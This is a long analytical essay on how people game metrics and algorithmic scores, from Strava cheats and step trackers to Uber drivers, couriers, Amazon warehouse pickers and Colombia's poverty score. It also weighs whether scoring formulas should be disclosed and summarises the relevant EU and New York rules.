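Strava finished rechecking its cycling leaderboards at the end of January 2026, according to the5krunner's *Strava Deliberately Removes 4 Million Activities from Leaderboards* (2026). Cycling Weekly's *Strava removes 2.3 million rides from leaderboards in clampdown on cheats* reports that Strava removed 2.3 million rides it suspected were done on electric bikes and 1.6 million that seemed to have been recorded in vehicles. The removals returned 293,000 people to the top ten on at least one leaderboard. Strava had already removed 4.45 million activities by May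 2025.

The company used a machine-learning model based on 57 factors, including acceleration, changes in speed and average speed uphill. These factors are harder to disguise than a simple total. A cyclist with a motor can slow down to a believable average, but may still climb too fast for someone who is only pedalling.

The millions of activities Strava deleted include honest mistakes as well as cheating. BIKE Magazin's *Fitness app deletes 2.3 million activities* points out that many vehicle recordings come from people who forget to stop the app before driving home. Others may have selected the wrong type of bike. These mistakes push honest riders down the rankings just as cheating does, so Strava has good reason to remove them without judging intent. Strava also checked only the top 100 activities on each leaderboard, where impossibly fast times collect, so the total doesn't show how common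 false records are elsewhere on the app.

Reports of cheating with electric bikes on Strava have fallen by 85%, according to company figures in Singletracks' *Strava says e-bike cheating reports are down 85% thanks to machine learning*. Users can report only the cheating they notice, so the drop doesn't show whether Strava's machine-learning model catches nearly all the cheats or only the obvious ones, missing those who use a motor sparingly.

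Some people get a stronger athlete to exercise for them. Marathon Handbook's *Strava Deletes Millions of Workouts After Cheating Cleanup* describes "Strava mules", who complete workouts on behalf of others. A model that detects the use of motor vehicles would accept these workouts, because a person did them.

### Walking more and enjoying it less

Most people who wear a tracker have nobody to deceive, but the tracker can still change what they do. Etkin (2016) tested whether it also changes how they feel about the activity in *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*. The experiments set no targets and offered no reward for doing more.

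In the first study, 105 students spent ten minutes colouring in shapes. Half saw a counter that rose each time they finished one. They coloured 8.7 shapes on average, compared with 6.9 for the others, but used fewer colours, and independent judges rated their work less creative. They also enjoyed it slightly less, at 4.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.1. The difference in enjoyment could be chance, but it appeared again in a follow-up with 160 people. Everyone in the follow-up clicked after each shape and saw either a number or a random letter, so interruptions alone can't explain the result.

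Etkin then gave students pedometers for a day. Some could see their step count, while others had a pedometer with the lid taped shut and believed they were testing its comfort. Those who could see their count recorded more steps but rated their enjoyment of walking at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for the others. Nearly everyone offered the visible counter had chosen to wear it, so the effect wasn't limited to people forced to track their steps.

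In another experiment with 100 students, some were told to check their step counts, some could choose whether to look, and others wore sealed pedometers. Among those who had a choice, 71% looked. Both groups that could see their counts enjoyed walking less than the students with sealed pedometers did, said it felt more like work and were less happy at the end of the day.

The rise in walking is suspiciously large. Etkin reports the step counts as logarithms, which I converted back to steps. The typical count was about 2,900 for students who could see it and 1,100 for those who couldn't in the first pedometer experiment, and about 3,200 and 1,500 in the second. A visible number seems unlikely to double people's daily walking when payments in randomised trials added only 607 steps. Almost all the students said they had worn the pedometer all day, but those with a sealed one had less reason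 to be careful about wearing it. The lower enjoyment is more credible because it came from a questionnaire and was unrelated to the number of steps recorded.

Whether tracking makes an activity less enjoyable seems to depend on how people think about the activity. Etkin had 310 students read for eight minutes, some with a running count of the pages they had finished. The count raised the average from 13.4 pages to 16.1, though some students may have skimmed. It also made reading less enjoyable, but had no significant effect on the enjoyment of students who had first been told that reading was useful and educational. Those students enjoyed reading less than the others even without a count. A person who runs only because a doctor told them to may therefore have little enjoyment to lose by using a tracker.

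Harder activities may also give different results. Jin, Halvari and colleagues argue in *Self-tracking in effortful activities* that progress on a demanding task can make people feel capable, whereas colouring a simple shape shows nothing about their ability. In their three experiments, tracking raised enjoyment and energy more for women than for men. The researchers attribute this to women's greater tendency to underestimate their abilities, and the benefit shrank when they first led women to overestimate them. One of the tasks was solving riddles for six minutes, so the results may not apply to running.

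#### When the counting stops

Etkin's last two experiments removed the count and let people carry on reading. Those who had seen a count read less than those who hadn't, and were less likely to continue at all. A health programme that gets people to take more steps for six weeks could therefore leave them less keen to walk afterwards. But these were short sessions with students. Someone who walks more for six weeks may get fitter or form a habit, and a few minutes of reading can't reproduce those effects.

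StepBet's records can't settle this because they stop on the last day of the challenge. Players who missed one weekly goal lost their whole stake immediately, and those who lost ended up taking slightly fewer steps than before they joined. They may have become discouraged, stopped wearing the tracker, or fallen short because work or family left them less time to walk. The researchers would need daily step counts to tell these explanations apart.

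De Buisonjé and colleagues cite research in which breaking a streak of successes made people try less hard, but effort fell less when they had a chance to repair the streak. They suggest letting StepBet losers back in with a double-or-nothing bet. That might keep some people walking, but someone who had just lost $40 would have to risk more. Letting players miss a week without losing everything would cost them less.

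### Is it bad to care about steps?

In the experiments, people with a counter did more of an activity but enjoyed it less. Nguyen's idea of value capture describes a more lasting change, in which the number becomes the person's standard for success. Etkin's readers did not seem captured in this sense, since they lost interest when the number disappeared. A captured user would be more likely to look for another tracker.

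Nguyen accepts that people often buy trackers because a score motivates them. Nguyen's objection is that a step count is an off-the-rack value, designed to suit what devices can measure and companies can compare across millions of users. People ordinarily adjust their goals to fit their own lives by trying one for a while, noticing whether it leaves them absorbed or bored, and changing it if it isn't working. Someone who adopts the tracker's goal unchanged skips this process.

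Nguyen gives a personal example from rock climbing, where climbs have difficulty grades and most beginners try to work their way up. Nguyen did this too and became miserable, then switched to looking for elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as possible. Climbing became restorative, although the new goal has no number that could go on a leaderboard. Nguyen also reports hearing from many people who bought a Fitbit to become healthier or happier and realised years later that they had forgotten that aim.

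Ridge (2021), in *The Value of Value Capture*, replied to an earlier version of this argument by distinguishing values that are inaccurate from values that make a person's life worse. Ridge argues that an inaccurate value can sometimes make life better. One cigarette does almost no harm and may give a smoker pleasure, so smoking it can seem reasonable, but the same reasoning applies to every cigarette, forty times a day for the rest of the smoker's life. A smoker who believes that every cigarette is a disaster is mistaken about each one but better off overall. An app that counts the days since a person's last drink or cigarette can help sustain that useful exaggeration.

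Ridge's point applies to any choice with this structure, including many choices about exercise. Missing one walk makes no noticeable difference to anyone's health, so on any wet evening there is a good case for staying in. Someone who believes they must reach 10,000 steps every day will go out anyway, even though the belief is false and there is nothing special about 10,000.

Ridge agrees with Nguyen, however, that people who fixate on 10,000 steps and give up the gym or yoga have gained nothing. Whether a step goal helps therefore depends largely on what it replaces. For a person who would otherwise watch television, even a crude goal is probably an improvement. But StepBet's players averaged nearly 8,000 steps a day when they joined, so many were already fairly active. The study did not measure their other exercise, so it can't show how often extra steps replaced something better.

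The two philosophers' advice conflicts in practice. Nguyen recommends stepping back to ask whether the goal still serves its purpose, while Ridge's smoker does best by refusing to reopen the question. A person can do both by keeping the rule every day and reviewing it every few months. Someone who reconsiders a 10,000-step target every evening will usually find a reason to stay in, but without any review they may still be walking on sore knees years later.

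## Interviews and fieldwork with gig and warehouse workers

Couriers and warehouse workers who ignore their scores and targets may lose their income, whereas someone who stops enjoying their walks because of a step counter can stop using it. Researchers have interviewed these workers and read their online forums to learn how they respond, and have found tactics that would be hard to recognise in company records.

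### What workers see

An Uber driver's phone shows a star rating from passengers, the share of trip requests the driver has accepted, and a map that turns red where demand is high. Uber also sends messages offering bonuses for completing a certain number of trips by a deadline. But many drivers can't see how long a trip will be before they accept it. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) reports on a nine-month study of Uber drivers, which found that the company had significant indirect control over them, although it described them as independent entrepreneurs.

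Food couriers receive an order on their phones and have a short time to accept or reject it. The platform tracks them by GPS and records how long they take. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which couriers with poor rankings lost access to the best shifts.

In an Amazon warehouse, pickers fetch items from the shelves and scan each one. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), workers reported that new pickers had to pick more than 200 items an hour (about one every 18 seconds), rising to 420 (about one every nine seconds) in peak season. If a worker scans nothing for more than a few minutes, the system records "time off task", which the worker may have to explain to a manager. One worker said that more than two hours of it meant instant dismissal.

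In most of these cases, a company sets the targets, software counts the work and may also assign it, and customers give many of the ratings. None of these workers was mainly trying to get a good assessment from an AI.

### Logging off to raise fares

Uber raises fares when an area has too few drivers for its passengers, a practice it calls surge pricing. If enough drivers log off together, the software registers a shortage and raises fares. The drivers can then log back on and earn more per trip.

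Möhlmann, Henfridsson and Zalmanson interviewed drivers in London and New York and analysed 1,012 posts on UberPeople.net, a drivers' forum, according to a 2017 announcement by the University of Warwick. They found drivers planning to stay offline to get surge fares. One told others to "stay logged off until surge". When another warned that Uber would find out, the first replied that the company already knew because it happened every week.

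These posts show that drivers discussed the tactic and that at least one thought it was common, but not how many drivers logged off or whether fares rose as a result. Anyone who stayed online would have had less competition for passengers, so some drivers had a reason to encourage a log-off without joining it. People who post on a forum may also be angrier or more interested in tactics than other drivers, and one person can write dozens of posts. To measure how often log-offs happened, researchers would need Uber's records of when and where drivers went offline.

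Drivers also avoided UberPOOL, a service in which passengers going the same way share a car. Some accepted the first passenger and then logged off or ignored further requests, which spared them a detour. Others ignored every UberPOOL request, although they had agreed to take them. One said the requests stopped after two or three days and joked about this supposed punishment.

*Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) groups Uber drivers' responses into guessing how the system works, resisting it, switching, and gaming it. Some drivers guessed that Uber stopped sending them trips when they were close to earning a bonus. The interviews don't establish whether it did, but a driver who believes this has less reason to trust the next bonus.

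### Playing Uber's reward scheme

In 2018 Uber redesigned its app for drivers and introduced Uber Pro, a scheme with points and status levels. Vasudevan and Chan (2022), in *Gamification and work games*, studied 157 forum discussions from the next two years, along with drivers' screenshots and videos. They describe "grinders", who pursued the rewards as Uber intended, and other drivers who used the app's features in unintended ways.

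One of Uber Pro's rewards let drivers see a trip's length and direction before deciding whether to take it. Outside California, drivers had to accept 85% of requests for 30 days to get this reward. A driver who received 100 requests could turn down 15 and still qualify, so it made sense to save those refusals for the worst trips. For this reason, one driver accepted almost everything except airport rides. Uber got a high acceptance rate but could learn little from it about which trips drivers were happy to make.

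Uber also changed how it paid drivers for surges. Instead of multiplying the fare, which was worth much more on long trips, it added a fixed amount to the driver's next trip. Some drivers then used a trick they called "Mario Karting", after the racing game. They entered a busy area to collect the bonus, then drove to a neighbouring town and used it on an ordinary trip. This defeated the purpose of the bonus, because passengers in the busy area still lacked a driver.

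Drivers who "longhauled" took a route with more miles than the one Uber suggested. The passenger had already agreed a price, so the driver's extra pay came out of Uber's share. Drivers argued that this cost passengers nothing, and some looked for longer routes that took no more time. But one driver asked passengers how long they had lived in the city and took the long way if they were new to it, which suggests that passengers had reason to object.

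"Shuffling" meant parking near the pickup point and avoiding the passenger for five minutes to collect a $5 no-show fee. Drivers argued about it more than almost any other tactic. Some said it was unfair to honest drivers and could get everyone into trouble with Uber, while others saw it as compensation for unfair pay.

Vasudevan and Chan reworded the posts they quote to protect the drivers, and they did not study how many drivers used each tactic. In one forum poll, more than 75% of voters called Uber Pro worthless, but the poll was in a thread complaining about the program, which drivers who liked it had less reason to visit. In a few other discussions, drivers proudly shared their ratings, badges and points. Others told them to look at their earnings instead, which is sensible advice for anyone at risk of surrogation, or treating the score as if it were the goal.

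### Freelancers who can't see the formula

Online freelancers also try to work out what a platform rewards. Jarrahi and Sutherland found that freelancers on Upwork tried to understand, get around or manipulate its algorithms, according to Cheon and Erickson. This is harder when the platform conceals its formula.

Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, followed what happened when a freelancing platform replaced its ratings with a score from a secret formula because nearly everyone had close to five stars. Over more than three years, Rahman combined interviews and records with observation as a registered user.

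Some freelancers' scores fell at the end of a project although nothing seemed to have gone wrong, while others' rose or stayed the same. Even the most successful freelancers couldn't work out why, and those who thought they had found a pattern met others whose experience contradicted it. Freelancers had no way to appeal. In *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2021), Rahman quotes a freelancer who compared the score to a grade based on unknown criteria and asked, "how are you supposed to improve?"

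Freelancers' responses depended on how much they relied on the platform and whether their score had dropped. Those who relied on it for work and had lost points tried to persuade clients to deal with them privately, although the platform could suspend them for it. Those who relied on it less looked for work elsewhere, but no other platform offered the same access to clients. Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, and others did less on the platform.

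The secret formula may have made the score harder to game, but it also encouraged some clients and freelancers to avoid it by arranging work privately, which earned the platform nothing. Rahman's interviews can't show whether this did more harm than the old, inflated ratings, because that would require figures on how much business the platform lost and how much better clients chose with the new score.

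*Algorithms and their Affordances* (Bellesia, 2023) reports that freelancers also differed in how they saw their scores. Some saw the score as a barrier, and others as a way of being noticed, as part of themselves or simply as the rules of the game. These views affected how they felt and what they did, so two people with the same score may respond differently to the same drop.

### Tricks in Amazon's warehouses

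In a two-year study that began in 2020, Cheon and Erickson followed three online communities of Amazon workers and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 American states. They did not observe anyone at work. Many of the workers they approached refused to talk, some because they suspected the researchers were connected with Amazon.

Interviewees described a system that often recorded work wrongly. Scanners logged people out in the middle of a task. A stopped conveyor belt could count against a worker who had done nothing wrong. One woman's record showed an hour's break while she was working, and she thought she escaped trouble only because she got on well with her managers. Managers could correct the data, so a worker's score could depend on whether a manager believed them.

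Workers also thought the targets ignored differences between jobs. A heavy item counted the same as a chocolate bar. One person said managers treated 99.6% of the required rate as underperformance if they saw no excuse for it.

Some of the tricks that workers used to raise their rates may have helped with the work, or at least done little damage:

- A worker with ten copies of a book was supposed to scan a copy, put it on the shelf, scan the shelf and start again. One man scanned the same copy and the shelf ten times, then put all ten books away together. If he counted correctly, the stock records were still accurate and he had saved some effort.
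- Another worker picked lots of chocolate bars first, which built up her rate and left time for something bulky such as a popcorn machine. If she did fetch the popcorn machine, the order made little difference to Amazon.

Other tactics could harm the work. A picker given a slow route, with items far apart, could log out for five minutes until the system gave the route to someone else. The picker would probably get a better route on logging back in, but the colleague who got the slow one would have a lower rate.

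"Virtual picking" is harder to judge. One worker used the printer on her cart to print barcodes for items and their locations, then scanned them where she stood. She said this saved pointless trips, and she may have been right if someone had already moved the items or would do so soon. But the scans gave Amazon a false record of where she had been, and one of her colleagues described mismatches between the stock records and the shelves as the company's biggest issue.

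Workers also used tricks to rest. They could gain a little time by scanning all but the last step of a task before a break and finishing it afterwards. One man asked a friend at the next station to scan an item for him while he was away so that the system wouldn't record time off task. People without chairs sat on cases of water. A few tricks let workers avoid work altogether, such as using a fake location to clock in before arriving.

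The sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory in the 1970s, noticed that he and his colleagues treated beating their quotas as a game. It relieved the boredom, and it also made them work harder for the company. Cheon and Erickson draw on Burawoy to argue that most of the warehouse tricks likewise suit Amazon because they keep productivity rates high. This is convincing for the popcorn machine but not for virtual picking. Burawoy's colleagues had to produce real parts to beat their quotas, but some of the warehouse workers could raise their rates with scans alone, and a high rate is useful to Amazon only if the goods move.

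Cheon and Erickson found little sign of the collective action that Uber drivers had planned. Warehouse workers shared tips online but rarely in person, because most workstations isolated them and the pace of work left little time to talk. They also suggest that Amazon's efforts to stop workers from organising may have discouraged them.

### How platforms respond

Workers usually can't see what a company does after it discovers a trick. Dasgupta and colleagues conducted 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers from ten food and grocery delivery platforms, including engineers, data scientists and people who ran operations.

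Managers often discovered tricks by luck, after a week or two. A courier might complete an improbable number of orders, or several customers might complain about the same person. The data rarely showed how the courier had done it, so managers had to guess and check. For example, when they suspected that couriers were faking their GPS location, they asked the restaurant who had collected the food or looked at which mobile masts the courier's phone had used.

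Managers did not always act on fraud. One recalled that in 2015 and 2016 everybody knew about it but nobody cared, because the business was growing. Another thought a healthy company would lose less than 1% to fraud. Even later, staff who worked on fraud could be at odds with the heads of national branches, who were judged on growth targets and so had a reason to overlook false orders that made their figures look better.

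When platforms did act, the new rules usually applied to everyone:

| What some couriers did | What the platform introduced |
|---|---|
| Rejected orders until the fee went up | A maximum fee |
| Marked orders as delivered without delivering them | A two-digit code that the customer gives the courier |
| Shared or duplicated accounts | Regular face scans |
| Faked their location | New versions of the app and plans for a code to scan at the restaurant |

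Couriers who had never rejected orders to push up the fees now faced the same limit as those who had. The handover code added time to every delivery. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that couriers who find loopholes are in effect testing the platform's software for free, and that the fixes leave all couriers with less freedom.

The code seems to have worked. One manager said that about 2% of orders had been marked as delivered when the customer hadn't received them, and that the code cut this to a tenth of its earlier level. Some of the drop may have come from customers, because the code would also make it harder for them to claim falsely that their food never came. This suggests that a platform can sometimes stop a trick by checking the outcome it cares about, with only a modest burden on honest workers.

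Managers saw strikes differently from tricks. They might negotiate with couriers who stopped work openly, and one manager said the company was willing to talk to unions it regarded as constructive. But platforms had also learned to limit the damage from strikes with software that could remove restaurants from the app, so that customers didn't order food nobody would deliver. One manager called the loss from a strike just before Valentine's Day "peanuts" and put it at about 13,000, without specifying a currency.

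Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that collective action may serve couriers better than secret tricks, which prompt tighter rules. The managers' accounts only weakly support this. The managers describe conversations with strikers but no resulting pay rise, and they have an obvious reason to present their company as open to dialogue. They also can't describe the tricks they missed, which may earn couriers extra money for years.

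### Gaming or self-defence?

People who agree on what workers do often disagree about what to call it. One manager told Dasgupta and colleagues that when somebody games the system, "somebody else is losing out". Many researchers prefer to call the behaviour "resistance" or "algoactivism", which puts it in the same tradition as strikes and go-slows. They point out that the company sets the rules, can change them without warning and may offer no real way to appeal.

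Each description fits only some tactics. Gaming a score isn't always wrong, so it helps to ask who is harmed and whether anyone has to rely on false information.

| Tactic | Does it create false information? | Who mainly pays? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding from a passenger to collect a no-show fee | Yes | The passenger |
| Faking a location to get more orders | Yes | Other couriers |
| Logging out to get rid of a slow picking route | No | A colleague |
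| Logging off together to raise fares | No, while drivers are offline | Passengers |
| Taking a longer route for a fixed fare | No | Uber, and the passenger if it takes longer |
| Having a friend scan an item during a toilet break | Yes | Amazon, slightly |

Hiding from passengers is the easiest tactic to condemn. The driver may be right that Uber pays too little, but the passenger didn't set the rate and loses $5 despite being on time. Faking a location is also hard to defend when it takes orders from couriers who are waiting where they say they are. The managers who complained about this had a commercial interest in stopping it, but their point about fairness is sound.

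The toilet break is the strongest example of gaming as self-defence. The friend's scan created a false record, but the man who asked for it was avoiding a penalty he should not have faced. The record is meant to catch people who aren't working, and nobody can work for hours without going to the toilet. Sitting on a case of water to rest sore legs doesn't even require a false record. If a target is too fast to be safe, a worker who quietly slows down may also be protecting their health, although none of these studies measured injuries.

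A mistaken score can also justify some manipulation. If a conveyor belt breaks down and a worker's rate falls through no fault of their own, using a trick to bring the rate back to what it would have been may make the score more accurate. But the same trick works just as well for someone who spent the time in the break room, and the company can't tell which happened.

Even a worker with a reasonable complaint can shift the burden onto a colleague. A target that ignores walking distance is unfair to the picker with the slow route, but logging out leaves the target unchanged and passes the route to the next picker. Telling a manager would be fairer to colleagues, but several workers doubted that managers would listen.

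Mass log-offs are the hardest to classify. Uber calls its drivers independent, and independent people may stop work whenever they like. The shortage is real while they are offline, so in that sense they deceive nobody. Drivers who think fares are too low could call a log-off a short strike. But a strike usually announces its demands to the employer, whereas a secret log-off makes passengers pay more without knowing why. Someone trying to get home late at night may have no alternative. The argument for log-offs is stronger if drivers first tried to negotiate openly and Uber refused.

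### How common is this?

Recent surveys suggest that many people work under such systems. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) reports on almost 4,000 responses from people in 15 European Union countries who do online platform work, such as programming or teaching. Software tracked the working time of 78% of them and monitored the screens of 53%. Most also had points or ratings, and between a fifth and just over a quarter used platforms that could suspend or remove them immediately for poor performance.

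Eurofound classes 43% of these workers as under "comprehensive control", which combines close monitoring with rankings, penalties and little choice of tasks. The share is over half among software developers, so this kind of management isn't confined to simple, repetitive jobs. The survey did not cover drivers, couriers or warehouse staff. *Surveilled and Directed* (Swaner, 2026) reports that more than one in five people in New York do gig work, and that many of them are concerned about how apps control what they do.

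These figures show how many people have a reason to game a score, but not how many do it. Interviews can't show that either. Sixteen warehouse workers can explain how a trick works and why someone would use it, but they are too few to show whether 2% or 60% of their colleagues use it. Cheon and Erickson also expect that some of the workers kept their best tricks to themselves in case the company read the study. Drivers on a forum may instead exaggerate their success.

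Interviews are just as weak at showing why workers game these systems and how much it costs. A driver who blames longhauling on low pay may be right, or may be justifying it afterwards. No interviewee could know how much mass log-offs added to fares across a city. Interviewing the company as well helps with some of this. *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms* (Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with Uber executives and engineers as well as a study of drivers. But counting log-offs or false scans would require the companies' own records, which platforms rarely share with researchers they haven't hired.

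## Whether to reveal how a score is calculated

A freelancer who can't see how a platform calculates their score can't tell how to improve, whether the score is wrong or whether to trust it. Revealing more of a scoring formula helps honest people improve, but it also shows others which numbers to fake.

### The case for secrecy

Some scores use behaviour that stops predicting the goal once people have a reason to behave differently. If a bank announced that it examines every transfer above $5,000, thieves would send $4,900. Honest customers would gain almost nothing from the announcement, because they have nothing to improve.

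Secrecy can also protect people who don't want to game a score. In Milli and colleagues' model, gaming leads institutions to raise their cut-offs, which burdens people who already deserved to get in. If nobody knew the formula, those people might avoid that burden.

The magazine U.S. News published the weights behind its ranking of American law schools, and some schools responded by gaming the ranking. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) reports that some cut the number of full-time students to raise their median test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment rate. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would no longer fully disclose its methods. Hiding the weights might not have helped much, though, because any dean could guess that test scores and employment would count.

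### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia began using a poverty score to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. Interviewers went door to door, mainly in poorer neighbourhoods, and asked about housing, utilities, schooling, income and family members. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families qualified if they scored 47 or less. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but local officials ran the interviews and processed the answers.

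Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that families' scores began to bunch just below the cut-off around the time local officials learned the formula. The government explained the formula to them some time after July 1997, in a presentation and a pamphlet. The number of families just below the cut-off jumped in 1998, and the jump grew over the following years. National household surveys, which gave nobody a reason to cheat, showed no such jump.

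Judging by the records, officials did much of the cheating. On a single day, one municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods, all of whom scored 31 and had the same answers for schooling, earnings and possessions. Nationwide, Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with half of the people in a national survey. The scores usually matched the recorded answers, so most of the cheats must have changed the answers rather than typing in a new score. They would have known from the formula which answers to change.

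Local politicians had a motive, because families who got insurance might vote for them or their party. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were closer. It also seemed smaller in places with more community organisations and higher newspaper circulation, where officials may have found it harder to cheat unnoticed.

This is good evidence that releasing a formula can lead to manipulation, but it doesn't show that full secrecy or full disclosure would have been better. The pamphlet went to the people best placed to alter the records, not to the public who might have caught them. The timing is also inconclusive. Many people at first believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and some politicians arranged more interviews around elections. As people learned that they needed a low score, politicians had more reason to provide one, and the formula made this easier.

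### Deciding at random what to reward

Not knowing what a score covers can lead people to work on everything it might cover. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which parts the exam would cover. Ederer and colleagues worked out when an employer could use the same idea.

Suppose the insurer wants its customers to do both walking and strength training, because a mixture is much better for them than either alone. Some customers find a strength session one and a half times as tiring as a walk, while others find the reverse, and the insurer doesn't know which customers are which. It could pay $5 for every session of either kind, or it could pay $10 a session for only one kind, chosen by a coin toss at the end of the month.

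The table shows the choices for a customer who prefers walking and is willing to put in the effort of ten walks a month.

| Sessions in the month | Pay at $5 for either kind | Coin toss: walking counts | Coin toss: strength counts | Average pay with coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 walks | $50 | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| 7 walks, 2 strength | $45 | $70 | $20 | $45 |
| 4 walks, 4 strength | $40 | $40 | $40 | $40 |

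If the insurer pays $5 for either kind of session, the customer will only walk, because that pays best. With the coin toss, ten walks could earn nothing, while four sessions of each kind are certain to earn $40. A customer who dislikes risk may accept $10 less on average to be sure of getting paid. Customers who prefer strength training face the same choice in reverse, so the insurer doesn't need to know anyone's preference.

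The insurer couldn't solve the problem by offering customers more for whichever exercise they find harder. Customers who like walking would claim to find it harder, collect the higher rate and do no other exercise. Ederer and colleagues prove that if pay rises by a fixed amount for each unit of work, no set of openly stated rates can get both kinds of people to do both tasks.

They also prove that an open scheme does better than the coin toss unless three conditions hold:

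- People know which task they find easier, and the institution doesn't.
- They dislike risk enough to do some of each task.
- The institution values a balance between the tasks more than people value sticking to their favourite.

Even then, people will want higher pay for the uncertainty, which may cost more than the balance between tasks is worth. The coin toss looks most attractive when people only slightly prefer one task and the institution can measure both accurately. A courier who can't afford to turn down work might have to accept the risk without extra pay, which would be cheaper for the platform but unfair to the courier.

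In this example, the insurer would do better to announce that it will pay $10 for every walk that a customer matches with a strength session. Four of each would still earn $40, ten walks alone would earn nothing, and nobody would have to gamble. Ederer and colleagues leave such rules out of their comparison because the general versions can be hard to describe and understand. They acknowledge that a complex open rule could achieve the same result as the coin toss at lower cost.

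Their argument also supports much less secrecy than many platforms practise. The customer knows that both exercises might count, how much each would pay and what the odds are, but not the result of the coin toss. A platform that hides what it measures can't rely on this effect, because people can't prepare for something if they don't know it might count. A coin toss also wouldn't help if customers could fake both kinds of exercise.

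### The case for disclosure

A secret formula may give an advantage to people with inside knowledge or the means to work it out. Colombia's officials had a pamphlet that most families didn't have. The Kenyan fraudster spent months testing a lender's app with 30 SIM cards, which few ordinary borrowers could do. Secrecy may therefore stop casual gaming but not determined fraudsters. It is hard to know how often this happens, because people who have worked out a formula have good reason to keep quiet.

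People also respond to scores they can't see, and often guess wrong. Many applicants emphasize their analytical side when an AI assesses them, regardless of what it rewards, and freelancers with a hidden rating drew conclusions about it that other freelancers' experience contradicted. Wrong guesses waste honest people's effort, but they can also protect a score by misdirecting people who try to game it. In Kenya, scoring rules were less accurate once people could see them, although Björkegren and colleagues considered this trade-off between transparency and accuracy small in that setting.

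Hiding how checks work may not make people more honest. In Protte and Mir Djawadi's experiment, students who didn't know the checking rules were not clearly more honest than those who did, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

Disclosure can also expose a badly chosen measure. If a school selected children by the books in their homes and published the rule, parents would buy books to get their children in. Uber could safely tell drivers how sharply they braked, because they would have to brake more gently to improve their scores. A company that is afraid to reveal what it measures should consider whether it is measuring the right thing.

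Some good measures still need secrecy. An exam would be useless if students had the questions in advance, even if they were an excellent sample of the subject, so schools usually publish the syllabus and hide the questions. Similarly, a bank could tell customers that it looks for unusual transfers without saying which ones it will check.

### What exactly to disclose

Disclosure can range from a notice that an AI is involved to the full formula. Some of this information helps people game the score far more than the rest.

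| What people learn | Use to an honest person | Use to someone gaming the score |
|---|---|---|
| That an AI is used | They can object or ask for a human | Slight, though it prompts guesses about what an AI likes |
| Which inputs count | They can check the data and see what to work on | High if the inputs are easy to fake |
| The weights and cut-off | They can see which changes matter most | Highest, because they show the cheapest way to qualify |
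| The reasons for their own result | They can correct errors and improve | Moderate, and higher if people compare notes |
| How to appeal | They can get a mistake fixed | Low |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The Kenyan experiment and the Colombian pamphlet both revealed the inputs and weights together, so neither shows how much damage revealing only one would do. But knowing the inputs isn't always enough to game a score. One Kenyan rule rewarded calls and penalised texts, so a person who knew only that both counted might have sent more texts and lowered their score.

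An institution can also publish rough weights without the full formula. Fair Isaac does this with its credit score, and the compromise seems sensible. Borrowers learn that paying on time matters a lot, and they can't easily fake a payment to a lender.

Telling job applicants only that an AI will judge them may be a poor compromise, because they then know enough to change how they present themselves but not enough to know what the employer wants. Employers should still tell them, since some will want to object, but should also say which qualities the AI assesses. Some applicants will then exaggerate those qualities, so naming them works best when the employer tests for them instead of asking applicants to describe themselves.

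Institutions should be most open about the reasons for a person's score and how to appeal it. A warehouse worker can't dispute an hour's break that she never took unless she knows it is on her record. Someone could use the same information to invent an excuse, but a reviewer can ask for evidence. When inputs are easy to fake, institutions have a better case for withholding exact weights and cut-offs, but they should then show them to an independent auditor. Otherwise nobody outside the institution can tell whether the secret rule is a good one.

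### What the law requires

The laws in the table below require different kinds of disclosure. The summaries are simplified, and some of the duties do not yet apply.

| | That AI or other software is used | Inputs | Weights | Reasons for a person's own result | A way to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Yes | Yes, in understandable terms | No exact figures | Yes | Human review |
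| EU AI Act | Yes | No general duty | No | Main elements of the decision | Complaint to a regulator if someone breaks the Act |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Yes | The main ones | Relative importance | Yes | Human review |
| New York City's hiring law | Yes | Qualities assessed and types of data | No | No | No |

#### European Union

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that seriously affects them, such as refusing a loan. They can usually also ask for a human to review the decision. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

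In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that such customers must get an explanation they can understand of how their data affected the result, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the outcome. That would help people who want to improve their score, but also people who want to know which data to fake. If a company says an explanation would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. The European Commission proposed changes to the rules on automated decisions in November 2025, so it's worth checking the current text before relying on them.

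The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which can include those used for recruitment, creditworthiness and education, according to the law firm COBALT. An organisation that uses such a system to make, or help make, decisions about people must tell those people. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that people seriously affected by a decision can also ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the data protection rules on automated decisions, this right also covers decisions that a human makes with an AI's help.

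An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed most of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. It is less clear when the right to an explanation begins. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the amendment's changes and gives no new date for that right, so people may already have it, or it may have no practical effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply.

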